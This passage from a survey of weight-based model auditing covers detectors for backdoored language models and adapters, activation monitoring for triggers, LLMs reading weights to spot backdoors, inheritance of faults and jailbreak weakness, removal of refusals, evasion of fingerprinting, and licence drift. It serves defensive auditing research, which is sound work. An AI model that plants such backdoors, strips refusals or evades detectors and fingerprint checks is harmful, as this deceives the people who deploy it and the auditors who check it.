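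In round 13 the test models had different triggers from the training models, and the detector did no better than guessing. This is the most worrying result in the table, because an auditor of public models can't expect attackers to use the triggers the detector was trained on. But on small image classifiers that Huster and colleagues trained themselves, the method reached an AUC of 0.83 to 1.00 on a kind of trigger that was not in its training data.

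Neuron order also affects detection. On four sets of image classifiers that each started from different random weights, the basic detector scored between 0.44 and 1.00. Sorting the numbers in each matrix by size, which removes the effect of neuron order, raised the scores to between 0.87 and 1.00. But on round 11's fine-tuned models, whose neurons already lined up, sorting lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80 for one architecture.

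Huster and colleagues also tested whether backdoored models have larger weights, which might be expected because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. In round 11, the average size of the weights was no help in identifying backdoored models, and a classifier that used the size of each matrix separately was right only 64% of the time.

A classifier of this kind generally needs about 50 labelled models of the same architecture, some of them backdoored. One TrojAI team used a method that can work without labelled models. In an image classifier, the last weight matrix has one row for each class. If a trigger makes the model assign any picture to one class, the weights in that class's row tend to have an unusually large sum, which a standard outlier test can detect.

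Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast but much less effective on large models than on small ones. They consider trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach. This method involves running the model and searching for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. They also found that detectors were very sensitive to ordinary training choices, such as the learning rate, and that clean models often have accidental weaknesses that resemble backdoors. For instance, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. The programme didn't cover language models with more than 7 billion weights.

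### Detecting backdoored adapters

LoRA adapters are convenient for this kind of audit because the file contains only the change to the base model's weights. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) expected a backdoor to show up as an unusually concentrated change, since backdoors usually link one trigger to one response.

The detector measures concentration by dividing the largest singular value by the sum of them all. If an adapter's change has singular values of 3, 3, 2 and 2, the result is 0.3. If they are 7, 1, 1 and 1, it is 0.7, so most of the change is in a single direction. The detector combines this with four other statistics: the largest singular value, the overall size of the change, how evenly the singular values are spread, and the kurtosis of the change. It calculates all five for the query, key, value and output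 matrices of one layer and feeds the 20 numbers into a logistic regression.

The researchers trained a separate detector for each of three language models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. They trained each detector on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. All three detectors classified every test adapter correctly.

The detector got a perfect score, but the test was fairly easy. The backdoored test adapters had the same two kinds of trigger as the training ones, and the clean adapters came from the same datasets. With only 50 clean adapters per model, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 5.8% (0.942^50 ≈ 0.05). The researchers also assumed that the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

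It isn't clear which statistics matter. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple measures of the size of the change perfectly separated clean and backdoored adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B. But Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that size was the weakest of their five statistics, with an average AUC of 0.57 to 0.61 when used alone. The size of a change also depends on ordinary training choices, such as the learning rate and training length. A detector that relies on size may therefore be detecting how a particular research group trained its adapters, and might not work on adapters trained by others.

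### Monitoring a model through its weight difference

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the weight difference to detect a backdoor when someone triggers it. The method needs no examples of backdoored models. For each of two matrices in every layer, it finds the 20 directions in which fine-tuning changed the matrix's output most. As the model processes text, the program measures the cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction, and records the lowest and highest values so far. It flags any input that falls outside the recorded range in any direction, then widens the range to include it.

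False alarms become rarer over time. If inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the *n*th one sets a new high or low in a given direction is at most 2/*n*. With *t* directions, the chance of any alarm is therefore at most 2*t*/*n*. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1% only after 256,000 inputs. The real rate falls much faster if the directions tend to reach their extremes on the same inputs.

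Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger. In eight of them, the method flagged at least 93% of the responses to prompts containing the trigger. False alarms on ordinary conversations stayed between 0.2% and 0.7%. In the ninth combination, the method flagged only 67% of the responses to prompts containing the trigger, although the paper's text gives a range of 93% to 100% for all nine. They attribute the low figure to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations. The result was much better with other trigger words.

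These percentages refer to inputs, not models. The method can protect a company that is already using a backdoored model, but an auditor can't use it to determine in advance whether a model has a backdoor unless the trigger happens to appear in the text the auditor runs.

The method is better suited to finding broader changes that nobody documented. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three official instruction-following models, OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and had a language model describe what the most extreme inputs in each direction had in common. Some of Qwen's directions concerned emoji, and all three models had directions for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. A follow-up test supported the emoji finding. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in half of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

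### Giving a language model a summary of the change

An auditor can't tell from a statistical detector's score what the model would do. Several research groups have therefore used language models to examine weights and describe what they find.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, November 2026) tested this on fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, a small model with 270 million weights. When the trigger was present, the main backdoor made the model write code that sent its web requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

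The reader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, saw only a one-page summary of how the weights had changed. To make it, a script subtracted the parent's weights from the child's and summarized the difference in 80 rows. Half of the rows listed the tokens that the largest changes affected most. For the other half, the script took tokens from the correct answers to six example tasks. It fed each token's vector into one part of the model's last layer, once with the parent's weights and once with the child's, and listed the tokens whose scores rose most from parent to child. In one backdoored model, the row for "test" showed that fine-tuning had raised the score of "invalid", and that none of 22 clean fine-tunes had done this.

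Astra also received the example tasks and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. It then estimated the probability that the model did anything else relevant to security, and Bulut counted anything above 50% as a flag:

| Models reviewed | Flagged |
|---|---|
| With the main backdoor | 40 of 47 |
| Clean | 7 of 320 |
| With the main backdoor, after removing the rows that show it | 0 of 47 |
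| With the main backdoor, when the description allows the new address | 1 of 47 |
| With a backdoor that adds an extra web request | 6 of 15 |
| With a backdoor that changes one character of the address | 0 of 12 |
| With harmful changes that another language model proposed | 2 of 16 |
| LoRA adapters with the main backdoor | 0 of 48 |

Astra correctly described the change of address in all 40 cases. The third and fourth rows are also good evidence that it used the summary and the description instead of guessing.

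But Bulut had designed the summary around the main backdoor, and it mostly failed on other kinds of change. It failed completely on adapters because they left the last layer's feed-forward block unchanged, so half the summary was empty. A small test on a model with a billion weights flagged all 9 backdoored versions and none of the 27 clean ones.

The script probably contributed more to this result than Astra did, because a simple program that looked for new words in web addresses on the same page also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, though it wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. Bulut found no statistically significant difference in overall accuracy between Astra and the program. Astra's clearest advantage was that it worked on the larger model without adjustment, whereas the program wrongly flagged 17 of the 27 clean models there.

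### Giving a language model the raw weights

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave Astra much less help in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra received the complete weights of two language models, 190 million per model, as plain text, and could read the files but not run code. The researchers told Astra that one model was poisoned, meaning that its training had included examples that planted a backdoor, and asked which.

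Astra chose correctly in all 10 attempts when the poisoned examples were mixed in throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when they came only at the end. Tossing a coin would get at least 7 right 17% of the time.

The researchers also gave Astra pairs of adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 800 million weights, along with the model's own weights. In 23 of 32 attempts, Astra correctly told an adapter that made the model lie or run scams from one that gave it a harmless personality. When one of the adapters had a backdoor, Astra was right in only 30 of 64 attempts.

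Astra never identified a trigger or described the harmful behaviour. In the 10 successful attempts, it noticed that the poisoned model had learned something about a few special tokens that rarely appear in normal text, and mistook them for the trigger. The tokens probably came from the gibberish that the backdoor makes the model produce. Where the poison came at the end, Astra usually concluded, wrongly, that someone had trained the model to stop writing early.

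Being told that one of two models is bad also makes the task much easier. In earlier experiments, Bulut gave a language model the weights and let it write its own analysis code. The language model picked the backdoored model in 17 of 17 pairs, but flagged only 2 of 17 when it judged each model alone. An auditor on a public hub is nearly always in the second situation.

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B to take the weights of tiny language-model-style networks, with about 2,000 weights each, and answer questions such as whether a network had dead neurons or an unusually strong pathway. The training networks had various harmless oddities but no backdoors, and they did not give the model a parent network for comparison.

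On 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks, the reader had an AUC of 0.93. At a threshold that caught 94% of the backdoors, it also flagged 20% of the clean networks. With four different kinds of backdoor, the AUC fell to 0.81 overall and ranged from 0.74 to 0.89. A simple statistic based on the attention matrices did slightly better on the easiest kind, at 0.93, but fell to 0.45 on the hardest. The trained reader's advantage is therefore that it still works on unfamiliar backdoors, at least in networks millions of times smaller than an ordinary language model. Kabra and colleagues did not test whether a smaller detector trained on the same networks would do as well.

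Raw weights can also reveal faults other than backdoors. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained small networks of 433 to 4,801 weights to screen requests for radiotherapy plans against four written rules, and used the training data to plant faults in most of them. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the rules and each network's weights, but no tools. It correctly named the broken rule in 16 of 18 faulty networks, including all 15 that ignored a rule or applied an outdated threshold. But it found only one of the three hidden triggers, and it judged only two of five healthy networks to be sound without being pressed for an answer. Running the networks on requests with known answers exposed every fault, so reading the weights was mainly useful for locating and repairing them.

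Auditors may be able to check much larger models if they can also run them. Bulut describes a recent study of 114 models with 8 to 31 billion weights and backdoors planted in a few neurons. Astra flagged 73% of them and Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. Of 103 unaltered public models, Opus 5.5 flagged two and Astra flagged one, but Astra gave no verdict on the other 102, so its low number of false alarms is less impressive than it looks.

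### Why a good detector still flags mostly clean models

Suppose a hub has 2.9 million models, slightly fewer than Hugging Face has now, and 1 in 10,000 contains a backdoor (nobody knows the real proportion). A detector that catches 95% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models would find about 276 of the 290 backdoored models. It would also flag about 29,000 clean ones, so only about one flagged model in 106 would have a backdoor.

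The results are worse with the error rates that researchers have actually measured. These figures generously assume that each method would work equally well on every model on the hub:

| Detector | Backdoors caught | False alarms | Bad models found | Good models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed above | 95% | 1% | 276 | 29,000 |
| Bulut's summary page | 85% | 2.2% | 247 | 63,000 |
| Kabra and colleagues' reader | 94% | 20% | 273 | 580,000 |

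For half of the flagged models to be bad, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,500. Showing that a detector achieves this rate would require testing it on over 30,000 clean models without a false alarm. Bulut's test used 960 clean models with separate training data, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested each detector on 50.

The calculation is less discouraging for a company checking one model from an unfamiliar supplier. If the company thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that the model has a backdoor, a flag from the assumed detector raises that chance to 83%.

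### Adding a behavioural test

A hub could use weights to flag models and then run only those, which would mean running about 29,000 models instead of 2.9 million. Reese and colleagues recommend following weight analysis with trigger inversion. This could also provide much better evidence, because other people can check a trigger and the response it causes, while a weight detector gives only a probability.

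The behavioural test doesn't have to find the trigger, because the backdoor slightly raises the probability of "invalid" even when the trigger is absent. Bulut ran each model and its parent on the six example tasks with their correct answers, and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely. This takes 12 short runs. Given this list instead of the weight summary, Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 1 of 160 clean ones. It also flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters, none of which it had caught from the weights.

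If a second test had those error rates on full models, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the weight detector, it would leave about 270 of the 276 backdoored models and about 180 of the 29,000 clean ones on the list, so most of the remaining models would have backdoors. But one false alarm in 160 is too few to measure the rate precisely. It could be nearly 3%, which would leave about 850 clean models on the list. It is also optimistic to assume that the mistakes are unrelated, since a clean model with an accidental weakness could fail both tests.

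A second test can't recover the 14 bad models that the weight detector missed, and a flagged model that passes the second test may still be unsafe. Bulut's comparison depends on example tasks similar to those the backdoor affects. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* notes a similar problem with its own behavioural detector, which needs probes close to the unknown trigger.

For a single model, it makes more sense to run both tests and investigate if either flags it. In Bulut's experiment, this would have caught all 47 backdoored models, while requiring both tests to flag a model would have caught only 39.

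## Tracing inherited faults and licence terms through a family

Qwen's models have over 170,000 descendants, too many to audit one by one. Auditing each base model once and applying the result to everything made from it would save a lot of work. This would also help with licences, since a parent's terms often bind its children. But fine-tuning can remove a parent's faults, add new ones or undo its safety training, and uploaders often replace the parent's licence with a different one.

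### What a child is likely to inherit

A quantized copy should behave almost exactly like its parent, so an auditor can assume that it has the same faults. A fine-tune is less predictable. Biases that the parent picked up from its training data will probably remain unless the new examples counteract them. A backdoor will often remain too, because ordinary training examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it.

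A model's weakness to jailbreaks (prompts designed to make it do something it would normally refuse) depends partly on its base model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares twelve models built from three base models, on both harmful and harmless requests. The results correlated at about 0.98 among models with the same base and the same later training, and at about 0.81 among models with the same later training but different bases.

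The gap of 0.173 was positive for every set of prompts, but its size is uncertain. The paper gives a 95% interval of 0.155 to 0.195, but with only three base models, the reported standard error of 0.023 implies a much wider interval, from about 0.07 to 0.27. The most similar models shared their later training as well as their base, so the 0.98 doesn't show how well a result carries over from a parent to a child with different later training.

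*One Leak Away* (2025) found that jailbreaks work significantly better on a fine-tuned model if they were developed on its own base model rather than an unrelated one. But *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025), which covers models that process images, found that images that defeat a base model often fail after full fine-tuning, even though the underlying weakness remains. An auditor who only repeats the exact inputs that defeated the base model could therefore wrongly clear the fine-tuned one.

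A child model loses safety training more easily than most of what it inherits. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even if all the new examples are harmless, and some uploaders remove refusals on purpose. Developers have tried to make models resist this, but defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why. A base model's good safety score is therefore weak evidence that its fine-tunes are safe.

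### Auditing the base model once

An audit of a base model is more useful when it finds a fault than when it doesn't. Suppose a base has 1,000 fine-tunes, of which 80% keep any fault in the base and 5% acquire a new one (these figures are invented). If the auditor finds a fault in the base, about 800 fine-tunes have it too. If the auditor finds none, about 50 fine-tunes are still faulty, and the audit doesn't help identify them.

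Finding a fault in a base model also makes its descendants much easier to test for it. Once somebody has found a backdoor's trigger, for instance, they can test a descendant for it in a few minutes.

So a sensible policy is to audit popular base models thoroughly and treat every fault found as a warning about the models derived from them, but never to treat a clean result as proof that those models are clean too. The auditor can reasonably extend a clean result to quantized copies after confirming from the weights that they are copies.

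### A recall, step by step

Suppose someone discovers a backdoor in the base model of IBM's Granite 3.1 family. (Nobody has reported one, but the family is a convenient size for an example.) A recall could go like this:

1. **Confirm the fault.** The auditor triggers the backdoor in the original files and records a checksum, a short code that identifies exact copies of them. If the developer has published earlier versions, the auditor tests those as well, in case the fault began there.
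2. **List the documented descendants.** The auditor follows the `base_model` tags through every generation. In Laufer and colleagues' snapshot, this would give 146 models. Only 18 are direct children, so stopping after one generation would miss 128 of them.
3. **Add undocumented relatives.** The auditor compares the base's weights with those of untagged models that have matching shapes. A loose threshold is appropriate here, because a false match only costs one unnecessary test, while a missed relative stays in use. In a public accusation of copying, the priorities would be reversed.
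4. **Sort the list.** Different kinds of descendant need different treatment, as the table below shows.
5. **Test the models.** The auditor runs each one with the trigger present and checks for the harmful response.
6. **Publish the results.** The auditor asks the hub to put a warning on each affected model and contacts its uploader. Models that nobody has tested should have a different warning from models that failed.

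| Descendant | What to expect | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Exact or quantized copy | Almost certainly has the fault | Flag immediately, then test |
| Fine-tune | May have kept, weakened or lost it | Test before clearing |
| LoRA adapter | The fault is in the base model that users load with it | Warn users, and test again with a corrected base |
| Merge | Other parents may have diluted the fault | Test before clearing |
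| Model trained only on the base's answers | May have learned the behaviour, but shares no weights | Look for it in training records |

The number of tests matters because fine-tuning might weaken a backdoor without removing it. If the backdoor now activates on only 2% of prompts containing the trigger, a test with 20 such prompts would miss it 67% of the time (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require 149 prompts. Testing all 146 descendants this way would take about 22,000 responses, fewer than Kahana and colleagues needed to find the best model in one Qwen family.

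A recall should also reach software that uses the models. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) searched public code on GitHub for the full names of Hugging Face models and found them in 194,674 projects. They then analysed the code and confirmed that 167,959 of these projects (86%) loaded a model. A recall could use the same method, but it would miss private code and any program that loads a renamed copy.

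### What happens when someone reports a model

In the known cases, hubs have dealt with one model at a time. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed a model that apparently let users generate recordings of Xi Jinping singing. Staff cited a clause against political use in the licence of a project the model was built on. A hub can therefore remove a model for breaking the licence terms of something it was built on. Hugging Face at first hid the details of the removal request, then revealed some after press coverage.

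Removing a parent model doesn't remove its children, as the withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed. A similar problem arises when training data is withdrawn. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that developers had already trained models on Books3, a dataset of pirated books, before it was withdrawn in 2023 after a complaint from the Danish Rights Alliance.

According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the EU market since 2 August 2026. But an order to the original developer wouldn't delete the copies and fine-tunes that other people have uploaded. To find those, the regulator or the hub would need a list like the one in the Granite example.

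### Licences change between parent and child

Licences on Hugging Face fall into a few broad groups. Permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, allow almost any use as long as people keep the licence text and copyright notices. Copyleft and share-alike licences require derived works to have the same or compatible terms. Non-commercial licences rule out business use. Licences written for particular AI models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, often prohibit certain uses and require developers to pass the terms on.

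The exact parent matters because licences can differ within one release. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights have an Apache 2.0 licence, while the 3-billion version is for non-commercial use. A test that shows only that a model resembles the Qwen2.5 series therefore can't determine which terms apply.

Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 parent-child pairs and found that the child's licence differed from its parent's in about 48,000 of them (15%). Most changes were from a restrictive licence to a more permissive one. Gemma's licence, for example, most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which includes Gemma's restrictions on use. Some children of models with a non-commercial licence had an MIT licence, which allows people to sell copies.

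Laufer and colleagues conclude that the pressure towards openness is stronger than the fear of legal action. That may be true of some uploaders, but carelessness could explain much of the pattern. An uploader in a hurry may choose Apache 2.0 because it is familiar, without reading the parent model's licence.

A changed licence isn't always a violation, since developers can usually add stricter terms to a model with a permissive licence. The trend also has exceptions. Laufer and colleagues arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fits the changes. The permissive MIT licence comes ninth, ahead of a non-commercial licence and one that restricts uses, so some changes go from permissive to restrictive.

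### How many changes break the parent's terms

Laufer and colleagues also cite a study by Duan and colleagues that tracked copyleft violations among about 15,000 models. Such violations are hard to define because the GPL, the best-known copyleft licence, covers software and has no clear rules for training a model. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!*, argue that somebody could take a GPL-licensed model and keep their own version closed without breaking the licence's terms. A count of copyleft violations therefore depends on whether the researchers go by the licence's wording or by what the original developer presumably wanted.

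Newer studies cover more models and more kinds of licence. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, followed licences from parent to child. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed them from models to applications, and *Don't Trust the Label* begins with the training data:

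| Study | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ajibode and colleagues | 250 different sequences of licences within families | 34.8% contained incompatible licences |
| Jewitt and colleagues, 2025 | 362,424 links between a model and an application | 35.5% conflicted with the model's licence |
| Jewitt and colleagues, 2026 | 87,639 chains from dataset to model to application | 37.5% lost at least one kind of licence |

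The results look similar, but they measure different things, and none is the share of models that break the law.

Ajibode and colleagues counted each sequence once, however many models followed it, so 34.8% means 87 of the 250 sequences. They then used a program to predict missing licences from configuration files and tags, which raised the total to 419 sequences and the incompatible share to 36.8%. The predictions can help an auditor decide what to investigate, but a predicted licence gives nobody permission because it is only a guess at what the uploader would have written.

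The 35.5% figure depends heavily on which rules the researchers apply. Under the European Commission's compatibility rules, which don't cover licences written for AI models, only 3.2% of the same links conflict. Most of the difference comes from applications with permissive licences that use models with AI-specific licences. These cases account for 85% of the conflicts. Jewitt and colleagues argue that these applications should include the model's terms. But a developer's MIT licence usually covers only the developer's own code, and a program that downloads a model at run time may not distribute the weights at all. So the true share of violations is probably well below 35.5%.

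The 2026 figure counts popular datasets and models many times, since each can appear in thousands of chains. It also covers only models whose uploaders name their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. The more useful finding is that permissive licences lasted from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, but share-alike licences in only 4.7%.

A model with a correct permissive label may still lack the licence text or a copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing* examined 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence and found that only 3.2% included both. Jewitt and colleagues warn that people who reuse the others may fall outside the licence's protection. The label is still good evidence that the uploader meant to allow reuse, and adding the missing files takes a few minutes. A label that contradicts the parent's terms is a more serious problem, because the uploader may have had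 no right to offer the new licence.

### Derivation and permission

A weight comparison can show that a model contains another developer's weights, but not whether that developer allowed it. Permission depends on the licence, whether the model's developer followed its conditions, and any private agreement between the two developers.

In the Pangu dispute, Zhang's test found overwhelming evidence that Huawei's model shares weights with Qwen2.5-14B. But Qwen2.5-14B's Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to modify the weights and release the result, as long as they keep the required notices. The match therefore isn't evidence that Huawei used the weights illegally.

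Other cases involve several licences. Duan and colleagues describe MixLoRA, which has an Apache 2.0 label. It is derived from Llama 2, whose licence has its own conditions, and from training data with a non-commercial licence. Comparing weights could confirm the link to Llama 2, but it wouldn't reveal the training data. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes speech models whose parent has an MIT licence for its code and a non-commercial one for its weights. An auditor who finds the licence in the code repository could easily apply the MIT terms to the weights.

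The law is also unclear about what counts as a derivative of a model. The speech paper notes that Creative Commons wrote its licences for creative works, and that no court has decided how they apply to model weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that "derivative" could cover not just fine-tunes but also a model's outputs and other models trained on those outputs. If courts took that view, some derivatives would share no weights with the original, so comparing weights could not find them.

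Weight evidence can still help developers enforce a licence. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes people who make minimal changes to a model and redistribute it against its terms. Without a way to trace the model, its developer may be unable to prove where it came from. A weight comparison can establish the connection, and the developer can then use the licence and its release date to argue that the other party broke the terms.

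### European rules for people who modify models

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The provider is normally whoever develops the model and puts it on the EU market. Someone who uploads a model to a hub can be a provider, but hosting the files doesn't by itself make the hub one.

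Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (its potential for large-scale harm). The main indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

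If the modifier can't find or estimate the original model's training computation, the limit is a third of a standard threshold, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> for any other general-purpose model. For a model without systemic risk that took 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, the normal limit would be 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, about 90 times the fallback. Identifying an undocumented parent could therefore help a modifier look up the parent's training computation.

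Most fine-tunes are far below the limit, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most of their developers won't become providers. Those who do usually have to document only their own changes and new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the new provider must also meet the extra duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

The rule leaves some gaps. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines don't specify whether repeated modifications add up. A developer who updates a model three times, using 15% of the original computation each time, would exceed the limit only if the updates are counted together. Computation is also a poor guide to some risks, because removing a model's refusals can take very little computation. The general test of a significant change might still cover such a case.

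Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from some of the documentation duties, but they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. A licence that prohibits commercial use doesn't qualify for the exemption. A provider who replaces a parent model's non-commercial licence with Apache 2.0 without permission could therefore appear exempt even though the original terms rule it out.

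The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to issue fines since 2 August 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes that providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office prefers to discuss compliance with companies before taking formal action, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

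Comparing weights can help establish whether a model was modified from another and, if so, which one. This could expose a developer who presents a new model as a light fine-tune of someone else's to avoid a provider's duties. It could also show that a company adapted a model it claims to have trained from scratch, in which case the company may have fewer duties under the Act than its claim implies.

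But weights are not a reliable measure of how much computation a modification used. A short training run with large steps can move the weights farther than a long run with small ones, and merging can change them a lot without any training. To check the one-third limit, a regulator would need training records, or at least the number of training examples and the size of the model.

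## Errors, evasion and misuse of weight-based audits

Comparing weights can cause harm even when the calculation is correct. People can misread a score when they accuse someone of copying a model, and those who do copy one can disguise it. The same techniques can reveal private information or help someone find a model that generates abusive images. Required documentation and cryptographic signatures would prevent some of these problems, but they do little for the millions of models already online.

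### False accusations

The mistaken claim about Solar forced Upstage to defend itself in public within a day, while its place in a government programme was at stake. A retraction may never reach many of the people who saw the accusation. Failing to detect a real copy usually does less damage, because the weights stay online and somebody can test them again with a better method.

Bin Adil and Aamir treat false matches as a defamation risk. They test every change to modelDNA on artificial models and don't release the change if any two independent models with the same architecture come out as a match.

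How sure an accuser should be depends on how much more harm a wrong accusation does than a missed copy. Suppose a wrong accusation does nine times as much harm, and the probability of copying is *p*. The expected harm is 9(1 − *p*) from accusing and *p* from staying silent, so accusing is better only when *p* is above 0.9, which happens to be modelDNA's threshold. If a wrong accusation were 99 times as harmful, the threshold would be 0.99.

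The calculation works only if the probability is accurate. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that they have tested the program's rankings more thoroughly than its probabilities, which come from a formula they fitted to artificial models. Thirteen real descendants are too few to show whether a score of 0.95 is right 95% of the time. False matches also make up a larger share of all matches when copying is rare, as with backdoors. A score of 0.90 is therefore a good reason to investigate, but not to publish an accusation.

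Abstaining when scores are doubtful avoids unfounded accusations but leaves some real relationships unconfirmed. For example, modelDNA's ordinary scan left the ancestry of AlphaMonarch-7B unresolved, although it is well documented. The program reports a contradiction only when an uploader has named a parent and the weights clearly point to a different one. It never counts an empty `base_model` tag against the uploader, which is sensible because most tags are empty.

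A published background distribution lets readers judge whether a score is unusual. Bin Adil and Aamir also publish their fingerprints and code, so an accused developer can rerun the comparison. An accuser should also show the developer the result before publishing it, since the developer may have training records that settle the matter.

### Evasion

Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, completely defeated ten recently proposed fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. A low similarity score is therefore weak evidence that one model was not derived from another when the developer had a reason to hide the connection.

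Checking several signals makes evasion harder because a change that hides copying from one check may not hide it from another. The copier has to evade every check without making the model noticeably worse. If four independent checks each had a 50% chance of catching a disguised copy, at least one would catch it 94% of the time.

modelDNA's four signals don't provide that much protection. Bin Adil and Aamir note that one kind of deliberate change defeats three of them together and leaves only the singular values. Against such a copier, the four signals work more like two, and the 94% in the example falls to 75%. The program does treat the disagreement as a clue, though, because unrelated models should normally score low on every signal.

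Training logs and early checkpoints add more independent evidence, because a copier who has disguised the final weights would still need believable versions of both. People copy a model mainly to avoid paying for training, so a disguise that takes nearly as much computation as training a new model removes most of the reason to copy. Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim to catch anyone willing to retrain on that scale.

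Most uploaders who don't list a model's parent are probably careless rather than dishonest. Evasion is a serious problem in a dispute over copying, but a much smaller one for someone mapping a whole hub.

### What weights reveal about training data

People who publish an adapter may not realise that it contains clues about their training data. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) worked out how many images a Stable Diffusion adapter was trained on. With the other settings held fixed, fewer images led to larger changes in the weights, probably because the model memorises a small set more quickly.

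Their method calculates the singular values of the change in each layer. It then looks for the most similar values among adapters with known training sets, and each layer votes for the number of images behind its closest match. The researchers used 75 to 90 known adapters for each test:

| Possible numbers of images | Correct | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 | 69.3% | 0.36 images |
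| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 | 86.1% | 1.48 images |
| 1, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 | 91.9% | 41.77 images |

Random guessing would be right 17% to 20% of the time. Accuracy rises down the table because the possible answers are farther apart, so the increase doesn't mean large training sets are easier to measure exactly. The method would do worse on a stranger's adapter, which might have 37 training images or an unusual learning rate.

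The number of training images is seldom sensitive in itself. But some attackers try to reconstruct those images from a model's weights, and they don't normally know when to stop looking. Salama and colleagues point out that the count would tell them. They also suggest a harmless use: a photo agency could charge customers by the number of pictures they used in training.

More recent methods, such as ProbeX and W2T, can sometimes reveal the subject of the training data too, with very uneven results.

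*Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz et al., 2024) showed that several fine-tunes of the same model can sometimes be used to recover its original weights. This could help an auditor reconstruct a deleted parent model, but it could also let outsiders recover the original model when a company has published only safety-trained versions.

Deleting the files later doesn't help once other people have copies, so developers should decide before publishing whether they can accept these leaks. Someone who has trained an adapter on private photos should probably not upload it.

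### Finding harmful models

A search that finds an unlabelled peacock classifier could also find an unlabelled model for making sexual images of a real person. Public hubs host many models that imitate real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Some of the targets weren't famous, including one person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

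At least 80% of these deepfake models were LoRA adapters, which take little data and time to make. Some creators used only 20 pictures, and one tutorial promised results in 15 minutes. Hawkins and colleagues examined 2,083 deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face more closely and found that 96% imitated women. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn* describes research in which 86% of Civitai users' requests for deepfakes involved LoRA adapters.

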